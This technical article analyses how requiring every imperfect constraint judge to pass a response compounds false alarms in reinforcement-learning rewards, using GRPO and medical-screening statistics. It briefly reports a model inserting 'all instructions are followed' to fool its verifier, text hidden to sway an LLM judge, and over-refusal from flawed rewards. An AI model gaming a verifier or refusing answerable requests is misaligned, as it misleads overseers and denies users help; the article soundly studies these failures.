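# How requiring every imperfect judge to pass distorts training rewards

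## What constraint judges decide and how their errors are named

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, and a program or a second model gives each answer a score, called the reward. Training then updates the first model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Most requests have several requirements. A reply to a medical question, for example, has to state the right dose and keep other people's details private. Developers often give each requirement its own automatic judge and then combine the verdicts into one number. The strictest way to combine them is to give the reward only if every judge passes the reply. Because judges make mistakes, this rule also withholds the reward from some replies that meet every requirement, and these false alarms become more common as judges are added.

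### Training on scored answers

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. A program or a reward model scores each answer. The training code compares each score with the rest of the group. It then adjusts the weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable.

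Comparison within the group distinguishes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, from the older method, PPO. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on GRPO combined with automatic checks of correctness.

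Write r_i for the reward of answer i, μ for the average reward in its group and σ for the group's standard deviation. The advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly the update favours or disfavours it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Working code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If two of a group's eight answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all eight earn 0, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that round.

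The formula doesn't account for why an answer got its score. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose scores 0, and so does a sound answer that a judge failed by mistake. In the group of eight, both get −0.58.

### Ten judges, one reward

A constraint judge is a model or program that returns pass or fail on one constraint for one response. For example, ten judges might check the reply to a user who writes, "My mother has arthritis. How much paracetamol can she take in a day?" Each judge looks for one fault: dosage errors, privacy breaches, invented sources, missed drug interactions, missing overdose warnings, unfounded diagnoses, advice to stop a prescribed medicine, contempt for the user, product promotion, or text in the wrong language. A sound reply might say that an adult can take up to two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours.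 It would add that people with liver disease or a low body weight may need less, and that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

Under the any-fail rule, a response earns the reward only if every judge passes it. With v = 1 for a pass and v = 0 for a fail, the reward is the product v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀. The rule is also called all-pass, all-or-nothing or conjunctive. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, defines its "All-or-Nothing" measure as the logical conjunction of all the evaluations. It contrasts this with the constraint satisfaction rate, which gives credit for each constraint met.

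### How judging rule by rule arose

The any-fail rule came late to this kind of training. The best-known early system, DeepMind's Sparrow, averaged its rule scores. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for a chatbot, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked people to provoke it into breaking one rule at a time. The team used their verdicts to train a model that estimates the probability that a reply breaks any given rule. During reinforcement learning, the reward added the mean of the rule scores to a score for how much people would like the reply. To choose among finished replies, Sparrow instead multiplied the liking score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply followed each rule. A geometric mean penalizes a single bad score more than an ordinary mean does, but with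 so many rules it is far from a veto. If a reply certainly follows 22 rules and follows the other with probability 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.82, against 0.96 for the ordinary mean.

OpenAI then replaced the human raters with a prompted language model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as that a reply contains judgemental language. The team combined the grader's probabilities in a weighted sum, which had 18 to 23 terms depending on whether the right response was to comply or to refuse. They fitted the weights so that better replies outranked worse ones, and added the sum to an ordinary helpfulness reward. Some terms were products, such as the probability that a reply was "ideal", which the team calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling. This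 was already a soft version of requiring every proposition to hold, but other terms in the sum could outweigh it.

From 2025 the lists became specific to each prompt, under the name of rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the data company Scale AI, set out the general form. A prompt x comes with k criteria. Criterion j has a weight w_j and a function c_j that equals 1 if the response ŷ satisfies it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

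$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with short and long lists. With k = 1 and a weight of 1, the formula reduces to a "verifiable reward", a single check of the response against a known answer or a set of software tests. The experiments covered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, and a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each. "Essential" criteria had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which are errors to avoid, 0.9. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt for GRPO to compare. The team also tried giving the whole list to one judge, which returned a single score from 1 to 10. That version has no explicit combination rule because the judge weighs the criteria internally, so nobody can work out its combined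 error from the errors on separate criteria.

*AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta by He, Li and colleagues (2025), applies the strict rule in full. They trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 if a verifier passed every criterion in the rubric and 0 otherwise. Conversations in the accompanying benchmark have between 6.1 and 9.8 criteria on average, depending on the category, so a panel of ten is realistic. A single verifier model checked all the criteria, but each check counts as a separate constraint judge because it produced its own verdict, with its own chance of error. Early in the project, the model began to insert lines such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier. He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every prompt, one against such self-praise and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. This was a sensible repair, but it also meant that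 every good answer had to pass two more checks.

Newer designs apply the any-fail rule to only some of the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum, then sets it to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns answers about images, satisfied criteria earn partial credit and a confirmed pitfall cancels it. The arithmetic of the any-fail rule still applies to the criteria that can cancel the reward, but there are fewer of them.

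### False alarms, misses and over-refusal

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is failing a response that satisfies the constraint. In the paracetamol example, the privacy judge might fail the sound reply for mentioning the mother's arthritis, even though the user brought it up. A miss is passing a response that breaks the constraint, as when the dosage judge passes a reply that allows twelve tablets a day.

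The false-alarm rate α is the share of compliant responses that the judge fails, and the miss rate β is the share of violating responses that it passes. Medicine instead uses sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it correctly identifies as healthy. If a violation counts as the disease, a judge's sensitivity is 1 − β and its specificity is 1 − α. For example, a privacy judge that fails 5% of compliant responses and passes 20% of violating ones has α = 0.05, β = 0.20, a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 80%.

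Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, combines both error rates into one number. It equals the pass rate of compliant responses minus that of violating ones, here 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that passes both kinds of response at the same rate scores 0, and one that passes violating responses more often than compliant ones has a negative score.

Under the any-fail rule, the panel's combined false-alarm rate matters most to good answers. This is the share of fully compliant responses that at least one judge fails, and it depends on both the judges' individual false-alarm rates and how much their errors overlap. If the privacy judge and the dosage judge tend to fail the same compliant responses, fewer are failed in total than if they fail different ones. Statisticians call errors conditionally dependent when, given whether the response is compliant, they coincide more or less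 often than they would by chance. Some dependence is likely when one model answers every question on the list, as in the work of He and colleagues.

The pattern of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among responses with the same true status, it doesn't depend on the content of the prompt or response. A systematic error depends on some property, such as a format or a keyword. For example, a privacy judge makes a systematic error if it fails every reply that mentions a relative's illness. Training can then teach the model to omit the illness even when it is relevant to the dose, because replies that leave it out receive higher rewards.

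The same pressure, if taken further, favours not answering at all. Over-refusal means declining or evading a request that the model could answer without breaking any constraint. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test set for this behaviour, defines it similarly, as withholding help when a safe and plausible answer exists. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Glaese and colleagues had already observed that a chatbot that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful.

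Mu and colleagues reported an extreme case in which their first model trained on human safety ratings had a perfect safety score but refused every request in the test set that it should have answered. They traced the fault to too few examples of bad refusals in the ratings. Judges that look only for violations can also miss bad refusals. "Please ask a pharmacist" contains no dose, health details or sources, so most of the ten judges in the example find no violation.

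### Same words, opposite meanings

Several research fields have studied these errors, but their names for them conflict because they use the word "positive" differently. In medicine, a positive result means that the test found the disease. Research on safety filters uses the word similarly. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen other models' output, defines the false positive rate as the share of safe content that the filter labels unsafe. Researchers who grade answers instead use "positive" for an accepted answer, so Rad and colleagues call a correct solution that goes unrewarded a false negative.

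Sensitivity and specificity also swap meanings depending on whether a judge looks for correct responses or for violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for the share of correct responses that a judge accepts. For a judge that looks for violations, that share is the specificity.

| What happens | Plain term | Medicine and safety filters | Verifiable rewards and answer grading |
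|---|---|---|---|
| A judge fails a compliant response | False alarm (rate α) | False positive | False negative |
| A judge passes a violating response | Miss (rate β) | False negative | False positive |
| Share of violating responses that a judge fails | 1 − β | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| Share of compliant responses that a judge passes | 1 − α | Specificity | Sensitivity, true positive rate |
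| Gap between the two pass rates | Youden's index (J) | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | True positive rate − false positive rate |
| One fail withholds the reward | Any-fail rule | OR rule, "believe the positive", "Any+" | All-or-nothing, AND over passes |
| A response fails only if every judge fails it | (no common name) | AND rule, "believe the negative", "Both+", unanimity | OR over passes |

The last two rows are also easy to misread, because "all must pass" is an AND over passes but an OR over alarms: the response passes only if every judge passes it, so it fails if any judge raises an alarm. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the OR rule, "believe the positive". Its AND rule, and the extension of that rule to many tests, "unanimity", require every test to be positive before the doctor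 diagnoses the disease. Anyone who looks up the formula for a unanimous panel in a medical paper will therefore get the formula for a far more lenient reward, which a response loses only when all ten judges fail it.

Medical papers also mostly combine several tests for one disease, which corresponds to a same-constraint panel, such as three judges that all check the dose. The ten judges of the paracetamol reply form a different-constraint panel, in which each judge checks a different requirement. The medical formulas apply directly to false alarms, since every judge can wrongly fail a fully compliant reply. They need more care for misses, because normally only one judge in a different-constraint panel checks the dose, and the other nine add little to the chance of catching a wrong one.

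Published false-positive and false-negative rates are easy to swap by accident. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. In answer grading, this means it accepted a third of the wrong answers and rejected about a sixth of the right ones, so α = 0.162 and β = 0.336. A reader used to safety filters would swap the two and enter a false-alarm rate about twice the real one. Youden's index would not reveal the mistake, because it is 0.50 either way. The rule-based checker in the same comparison had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so it rejected about one right answer in ten and accepted no wrong ones. With the rates swapped, it would appear never to reject a right answer, and a developer could combine ten such checkers under the any-fail rule without expecting to lose any good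 responses.

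## Working out the combined error rate

Calculating the combined error rate requires knowing how often each judge rejects correct answers and assuming how often the judges reject the same ones. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based checker that rejects 10.4% of correct answers. If answers had to pass ten such checkers with independent errors, about two thirds of correct answers would be rejected.

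### Multiplying the pass rates

Take a response that satisfies every constraint. Judge i passes it with probability 1 − α_i. Suppose that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one judge makes a false alarm from another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all n judges pass the response is then the product of their pass rates, and the combined false-alarm rate A is the remainder:

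$$A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-\alpha_i)$$

In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025), Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou derive the same result for any number of medical tests when one positive is enough for a diagnosis. The combined specificity is then the product of the separate specificities.

| Judges | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
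| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 87.8% |

When the combined error rate is small, it is close to the sum of the judges' individual rates. For example, ten judges at 1% wrongly fail 9.6% of compliant responses. The rate grows more slowly as judges are added, because more of each new judge's errors fall on responses that another judge has already failed. A panel wrongly fails half of compliant responses once it has 69 judges at 1%, 14 at 5% or 7 at 10%.

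One poor judge can cause most of the wrongful failures. If nine judges each fail 1% of compliant responses and a tenth fails 20%, together they fail 26.9%, although their average rate is only 2.9%. Bringing the tenth judge down to 1% would cut the total to 9.6%.

The formula also shows how much the combined false-alarm rate rises when a fix adds criteria, such as the two that He and colleagues added to every prompt. If each check had a false-alarm rate of 5%, going from eight criteria to ten would raise the combined rate from 33.7% to 40.1%.

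### Ten judges of one constraint, or one judge each of ten

The combined false-alarm rate is the same for both kinds of panel, but the miss rate is not.

In a same-constraint panel, a response with a wrong dose earns the reward only if every judge overlooks the error. If the judges' errors are independent, the combined miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates, Πβ_i, which shrinks very fast as judges are added. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of three COVID-19 antigen tests. Separately, the tests miss 25%, 32% and 31% of infected people with symptoms. If one positive result is enough, the three together miss 2.5%, and their combined false-positive rate is only 1.3% because each test rarely raises a false alarm. The calculation assumes independence, which Böttcher and colleagues warn may not hold for these tests.

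In a different-constraint panel, only the dosage judge is looking for the wrong dose. The other nine judges check constraints that the response satisfies, so they can stop it only by raising a false alarm. More generally, if B is the set of constraints that a response breaks, its chance of earning the reward is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_{i \in B} \beta_i \times \prod_{i \notin B} (1-\alpha_i)$$

With one violation, α = 5%, and β = 20%, this is 0.20 × 0.95⁹, or 12.6%. The table compares several panels at those error rates. It includes only responses that either comply fully or get just the dose wrong.

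| Panel | Compliant responses failed | Wrong doses passed | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dosage judge | 5.0% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Two dosage judges | 9.8% | 4% | 0.86 |
| Three dosage judges | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.85 |
| Ten dosage judges | 40.1% | 0.00001% | 0.60 |
| One dosage judge, nine judges of other constraints | 40.1% | 12.6% | 0.47 |

A second dosage judge is worth adding here because it removes four fifths of the remaining misses while failing about 5% more of the compliant responses. Youden's index has begun to fall by the third judge. With ten judges, almost no misses remain, but two in five compliant responses go unrewarded.

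The nine judges of other constraints do much worse on doses. Out of 100 responses with a wrong dose, the dosage judge fails 80, and the others fail about 7 of the remaining 20, for reasons unrelated to the dose. Out of 100 compliant responses, the dosage judge fails 5 and the others fail another 35. Adding the nine judges multiplies both pass rates, and therefore Youden's index for doses, by 0.95⁹, or 0.63. Their job is to catch other faults, and without a privacy judge a privacy breach would usually pass. But a developer who measures only the panel's miss rate on wrong doses, 12.6%, will think the panel is better at checking doses than it is, because the dosage judge still misses one wrong dose in five.

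Responses that break several constraints are less likely to pass, because a separate judge checks each constraint. With two violations and the same error rates, the chance of passing falls to 0.20² × 0.95⁸, or 2.7%.

### When judges fail the same responses

Developers often have no evidence for the assumption that judges err independently. If ten judges each wrongly fail 50 of 1,000 compliant responses, the combined error rate depends on how much their errors overlap. If all ten fail the same 50 responses, the rate is 5%. If no two judges fail the same response, 500 responses lose the reward and the rate is 50%. If the errors are independent, about 401 responses lose the reward, a rate of about 40%.

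These extremes hold in general. The panel fails at least as many responses as its strictest judge does, and it can't fail more than the judges' separate totals added together:

$$\max_i \alpha_i \;\le\; A \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\Bigr)$$

Statisticians call such limits Boole–Fréchet inequalities. Böttcher and colleagues state them in terms of specificity and point out that no tighter limits are possible if only the separate error rates are known. For ten judges at 5%, the independence estimate is 40%, and the real rate could be up to 35 points lower but at most 10 points higher. For ten judges at 1%, the limits are 1% and 10% and the independence estimate is 9.6%, so for accurate judges the product formula gives a figure close to the highest possible rate.

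For two judges, a covariance term measures the overlap exactly. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, gives the combined specificity as the product of the two specificities plus their covariance. In terms of false alarms:

$$A = 1 - \bigl[(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2) + c\bigr]$$

Here c is the share of compliant responses that both judges fail, minus the share expected by chance, α₁α₂. Two independent judges that each fail 5% of compliant responses have a combined error rate of 9.75%. If both instead fail the same 2% of compliant responses, then c = 0.0175 and the combined rate is 8%.

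The covariance can also be negative, which makes the combined rate higher than it would be if the errors were independent. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) uses invented data in which a CT scan wrongly suggests lung cancer in 28.6% of healthy patients and an MRI scan does so in 38%. If a positive on either scan counts as a positive result, the estimated combined rate is 57.7%, compared with 55.7% if the errors were independent and an upper limit of 66.6%. The estimate is above the independent rate because both scans are wrong about only 8.8% of healthy patients, rather than the 10.9% expected by chance.

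Fanshawe and colleagues describe the most extreme case, two tests that always disagree. Under the OR rule, the pair has a specificity of zero because one test is positive for every healthy patient. Accurate judges can't disagree about every compliant response, because their false-alarm rates would have to add up to 100%.

Positive overlap is more likely when judges work alike. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnostic tests in animals, notes that tests based on similar principles tend to agree in their wrong decisions. This overlap makes the product Πβ_i too optimistic for a same-constraint panel. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests, two at a time, on blood samples of known status. On average, both tests in a pair detected an infected person 1.42 times as often as they would if the tests were independent. If each test detects 62%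 of infections, that ratio means both miss 31% of them, compared with 14% under independence.

The corresponding ratio for healthy samples was 0.99, but this is weak evidence that the tests' false alarms are independent. The ratio is based on how often both tests were correctly negative, and overlap hardly changes this when false alarms are rare. If two tests each fail 5% of healthy samples, even complete overlap would raise the ratio only to 1.05. A far more sensitive check is to measure the fraction of compliant responses that both judges fail and compare it with α₁α₂.

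### What an extra judge can change

Whatever the overlap, adding a judge under the any-fail rule can never lower the rate of false rejections or raise the rate of false acceptances, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Bounded Loops*. (They write α for false acceptances and β for false rejections, the reverse of the usage here.) The proof is that a violating response passes the larger panel only if it also passes the smaller one, so the larger panel misses no violation that the smaller one catches. The larger panel also fails every compliant response that the smaller one fails.

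The result holds for any new judge, even a biased or broken one. For example, a judge that fails half of all responses by tossing a coin halves the miss rate, but it also takes the reward away from half of the good responses that used to earn it. A drop in misses after adding a judge is therefore not evidence that the judge can recognise a violation.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the theorem to argue for combining a language-model judge with a fixed program that checks an AI agent's work. Someone who hides text in the work to make the model pass it gains nothing, because the program must pass it too. The combination causes more false rejections, but their system can partly make up for these by letting the agent try again until it has used up its budget. False rejections do more harm in a training reward, because each one counts against a good response in the update. Training also changes which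 responses the judges evaluate next, whereas the theorem covers a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't guarantee error rates later in training.

### Checking the formula against cancer screening

Screening for several cancers closely resembles a panel in which each judge checks a different constraint. Each test looks for one cancer, and a healthy person avoids further investigation only if every test is negative.

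Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs*, modelled a year of screening for 100,000 American adults aged 50 to 79. In one scenario, women took ten single-cancer blood tests and men took seven, each with a false-positive rate of 11%. The formula gives a 68.8% chance of at least one false positive for ten tests and 55.8% for seven. With equal numbers of women and men, the average is 62.3%, which matches the system-wide rate in the paper.

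The tests produced 93,289 false positives among about 62,000 people, an average of 1.5 per affected person. In the other scenario, everyone took a single test for all ten cancers, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It produced 497 false positives but found fewer cancers, 298 compared with 412.

GRAIL, which makes a multi-cancer test of this kind, funded the study, and several authors were current or former GRAIL employees. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the 11%. That figure comes from mammography, and the paper describes it as roughly the middle of a 5–15% range for approved screening tests. At 5%, the same calculation gives a system-wide rate of 35%, and at 15% it gives 74%. The model also assumes independence, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

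The formula can be checked against observed results from people who took several screening tests. *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening* (Croswell, Kramer and colleagues, 2009) reports such results for 68,436 people aged 55 to 74 in the American Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial. Each participant could take up to 14 tests over three years. Men had chest X-rays, bowel examinations with a flexible scope, rectal examinations of the prostate, and a blood test for prostate cancer. Women had the same lung and bowel tests, plus an ultrasound scan and a blood test for ovarian cancer. A positive result counted as false if doctors did not diagnose the cancer being tested for within three years.

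43% of participants had at least one false positive. Many skipped tests, so the team estimated the risk after a given number of tests using a form of survival analysis, which follows each person until their first false positive or the last test they took. The supplementary tables from Croswell and colleagues also list the rates for each type of test. Multiplying the first-time pass rates gives the predictions below.

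| Tests | Predicted under independence | Estimated from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Four different tests, men | 39.1% | 36.7% |
| Four different tests, women | 27.2% | 26.2% |
| Four chest X-rays, men | 32.0% | 22.3% |
| Four chest X-rays, women | 28.4% | 21.5% |
| All 14 tests, men | 76.1% | 60.4% |
| All 14 tests, women | 60.2% | 48.8% |

The formula's prediction is off by less than three percentage points for four different tests, but it is far too high for repeats of one test. This is probably because a harmless scar on the lung shows up every year, while someone whose first X-ray was clear is likely to have a clear one next time. The 14-test predictions cover both different tests and repeats, and they are also too high. They are rougher than the others because only about a quarter of participants had the chance of a second bowel examination within the three years.

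Even slight dependence between repeated tests can substantially change the combined error rate. Haug and Coupé (2020), in *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, modelled a stool test with a 2% false-positive rate, taken every year from age 50 to 74. If results were independent, 26,260 of 100,000 people would have at least one false positive by the end. When the model lowered the rate by one percentage point for anyone with an earlier correct negative, the number fell to 15,463, about 40% less. The one-point reduction was an assumption, although earlier studies had found that false positives declined between the first and second rounds.

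This casts doubt on the largest figures in the screening literature. In *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, White and Algeri (2023) applied the formula to official American screening advice for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. They put the lifetime risk of at least one false positive at 85.5% for women and 38.9% for men in their baseline groups. They call these estimates lower bounds because they left out individual risk factors that can lead to extra screening. But they also treated every repeat of a test as independent, which the PLCO data suggest inflates the estimates.

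Language-model judges may fall between these cases. Dosage errors and product promotion are different problems, but when one model checks for both, anything in a response that makes the model less accurate can affect both verdicts.

### Twenty-three rules for a coding agent

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested a system that is closer to a panel of constraint judges. It checks each action a coding agent proposes, such as a shell command or a message, against a list of rules covering things like deleting data permanently or reading passwords. The judges were "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each question without writing any text. An action counted as interrupted if the probability for any of 23 rules reached 0.5. The system guards a working agent and isn't a training reward, but it combines verdicts in the same way, since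 one alarm is enough to interrupt an action.

In the main comparison, the model Jev 1.14 had an average false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule when each rule was a one-sentence definition. It interrupted 77 of 252 actions that broke none of the rules (30.6%). After the rule texts gained examples and counterexamples, the per-rule rate fell to 0.83% and the share of these actions it interrupted fell to 4.8%.

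Both results confirm that small rates accumulate, but they are well below the 44% and 17% that the formula gives for 23 independent rules. The gap could mean that the false alarms cluster on the same few actions, but the published figures can't establish this because the per-rule rate is for a different set of actions.

The formula needs each rule's false-alarm rate on clean actions, but Beno's per-rule rate covers every case in which a rule was not broken, including cases where the action broke some other rule. In the main test set, only 5,796 of these 23,501 verdicts, about a quarter, concerned clean actions. Most of the rest came from hazardous actions, which may cause more false alarms. For example, a command that copies a password file to an outside server breaks some rules and looks as if it might break several others. If Jev's false-alarm rate on clean actions was 1.6% instead of 2.49%,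 independent errors would produce the observed 30.6% without any clustering.

Other models in the study prove that the two rates differ.

| Model and rule text | False positives per rule | Predicted for 23 independent rules | Clean actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, definitions | 2.49% | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14, with examples | 0.83% | 17.4% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions, definitions | 2.70% | 46.7% | 21.8% |
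| Liquid d1-ultra, with examples | 0.23% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Clef Flash, definitions | 0.46% | 10.1% | 12.3% |

Liquid d1-ultra interrupted 6.0% of clean actions, although 23 times its per-rule rate is only 5.3%. Clef Flash interrupted 12.3%, although its rates add up to only 10.6%. The combined rate can never exceed the sum of the per-rule rates, so both models must have raised more false alarms per rule on clean actions than they did on average. The per-rule rate doesn't rank the models reliably either, since OpenAI's model had a higher one than Jev but interrupted fewer clean actions. Beno advises developers to measure interruptions per action instead of false positives per rule. For a reward, the equivalent is to run the whole panel on responses known to be compliant and count how many it fails.

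The study also shows that a bad action is easier to catch when it breaks several rules. The hazardous actions in the main test set broke about two rules on average. With one-sentence definitions, Jev missed 10.7% of individual violations, but it missed every violation in only 3.1% of hazardous actions. The 3.1% includes any actions that Jev stopped only because of a false alarm on another rule.

The clearer rule texts reduced both kinds of error. As Jev's false positives fell, the share of violations it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Changing the cut-off would have improved one rate and worsened the other. Detection improved for all 23 models compared, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and false positives per rule fell for 21 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the examples without seeing any test cases. A second set, written independently by GPT-6, gave Jev similar results, with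 4.4% of clean actions interrupted.

Strong models seem to improve because they are told where a rule stops, rather than because they match particular words. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions, detection on the ten strongest models changed by half a point or less. Three strong models also did about as well when the same boundaries appeared as ordinary paragraphs. Weaker models relied more on the details, and six of them lost 2 to 10 points of detection without the names.

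On a smaller set of new scenarios, Jev interrupted 4 of 60 clean actions, down from 15. These numbers are small. Even in the main test, the size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 13 to 41 percentage points. All the actions were synthetic, and language models wrote and labelled them.

The labels also followed a rulebook more detailed than the one-sentence definitions. Beno acknowledges that some misses under the short definitions may have been defensible readings of a rule. The same could be true of some false alarms, and if so, the examples helped partly by showing the models what the labellers meant. Similarly, if a developer writes a one-line criterion for a reward and a judge reads it more broadly than the developer meant, good responses lose the reward, even if the judge's reading is reasonable.

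## What the combined errors do to learning

If a panel's false alarms are random, the model still learns to comply, but more slowly, and with a limited training budget it also ends up less accurate. If the false alarms follow a pattern, the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

### Which way training moves

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, every response to a prompt is either good or bad. A judge passes a good response with probability 1 − α and a bad one with probability β, whatever else the response contains. Since GRPO divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation, σ, the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by

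$$\frac{(1-\alpha)-\beta}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all responses that pass. Suppose half the responses are good. A perfect judge passes half of them, so σ is 0.5 and the gap is 1/0.5, or 2. A judge with α = 5% and β = 20% passes 57.5%, and the gap shrinks to 0.75/0.494, or 1.52.

If p is the probability of a bad response and η is the learning rate, the model's behaviour changes over time as

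$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive, so bad responses become rarer when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At zero, training has no direction. The equation also predicts slow progress on prompts where nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight programs per problem. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then randomly flipped some at chosen rates. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

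| False-alarm rate α | Miss rate β | J | Problems solved | Change from untrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As the theory predicts, training switches from improving the model to harming it when the judge becomes worse than chance. A judge that wrongly failed 70% of correct programs still improved the model, while one that was slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The theory also predicts that every judge with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy, given enough time, but the experiment stopped after 1,410 updates, too early to confirm this.

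The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. The untrained model solved only about 13% of the problems, so the judge with false alarms passes 4% of programs and the judge with misses passes 74%. A pass stands out more from its group when passes are rare. If all problems are equally hard, the average gap for groups of eight is 0.75 with the false alarms and 0.60 with the misses. The order reverses once the model solves most problems.

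*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports that misses do more harm than false alarms, at lower error rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after training with GRPO and correct verdicts. Random false alarms at rates of 5% and 10% lowered this to 48.2% and 47.8%, while misses at the same rates lowered it to 47.6% and 46.8%. Each figure averages only three runs, so the smallest difference may be due to chance.

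### Ten judges and one signal

Under the any-fail rule, the J that matters is the panel's, and it can differ for each constraint. If errors are independent, the panel's index for responses that break only constraint j is

$$\prod_{i}(1-\alpha_i) \;-\; \beta_j\prod_{i\neq j}(1-\alpha_i) \;=\; J_j\prod_{i\neq j}(1-\alpha_i)$$

The formula multiplies judge j's own index by the pass rates of all the other judges, so nine other judges, each with α = 5%, reduce the dosage judge's index from 0.75 to 0.47. The table keeps β at 20%, and its last column assumes that half the responses comply and the other half break one constraint.

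| Judges | Index at α = 1% | Index at α = 5% | Advantage gap at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Random, independent false alarms weaken the signal but can't reverse it, however many judges there are, because the product of pass rates can't be negative. Good judges also can't make up for a bad one. If the dosage judge passes right and wrong doses equally often, its index is zero, and so is the panel's index for doses, even if the other nine judges are perfect. The panel's overall accuracy could still look good.

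Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that training time is proportional to 1/J, so a J of 0.47 means about 2.1 times as many updates as with perfect judges, compared with 1.3 times for the dosage judge alone.

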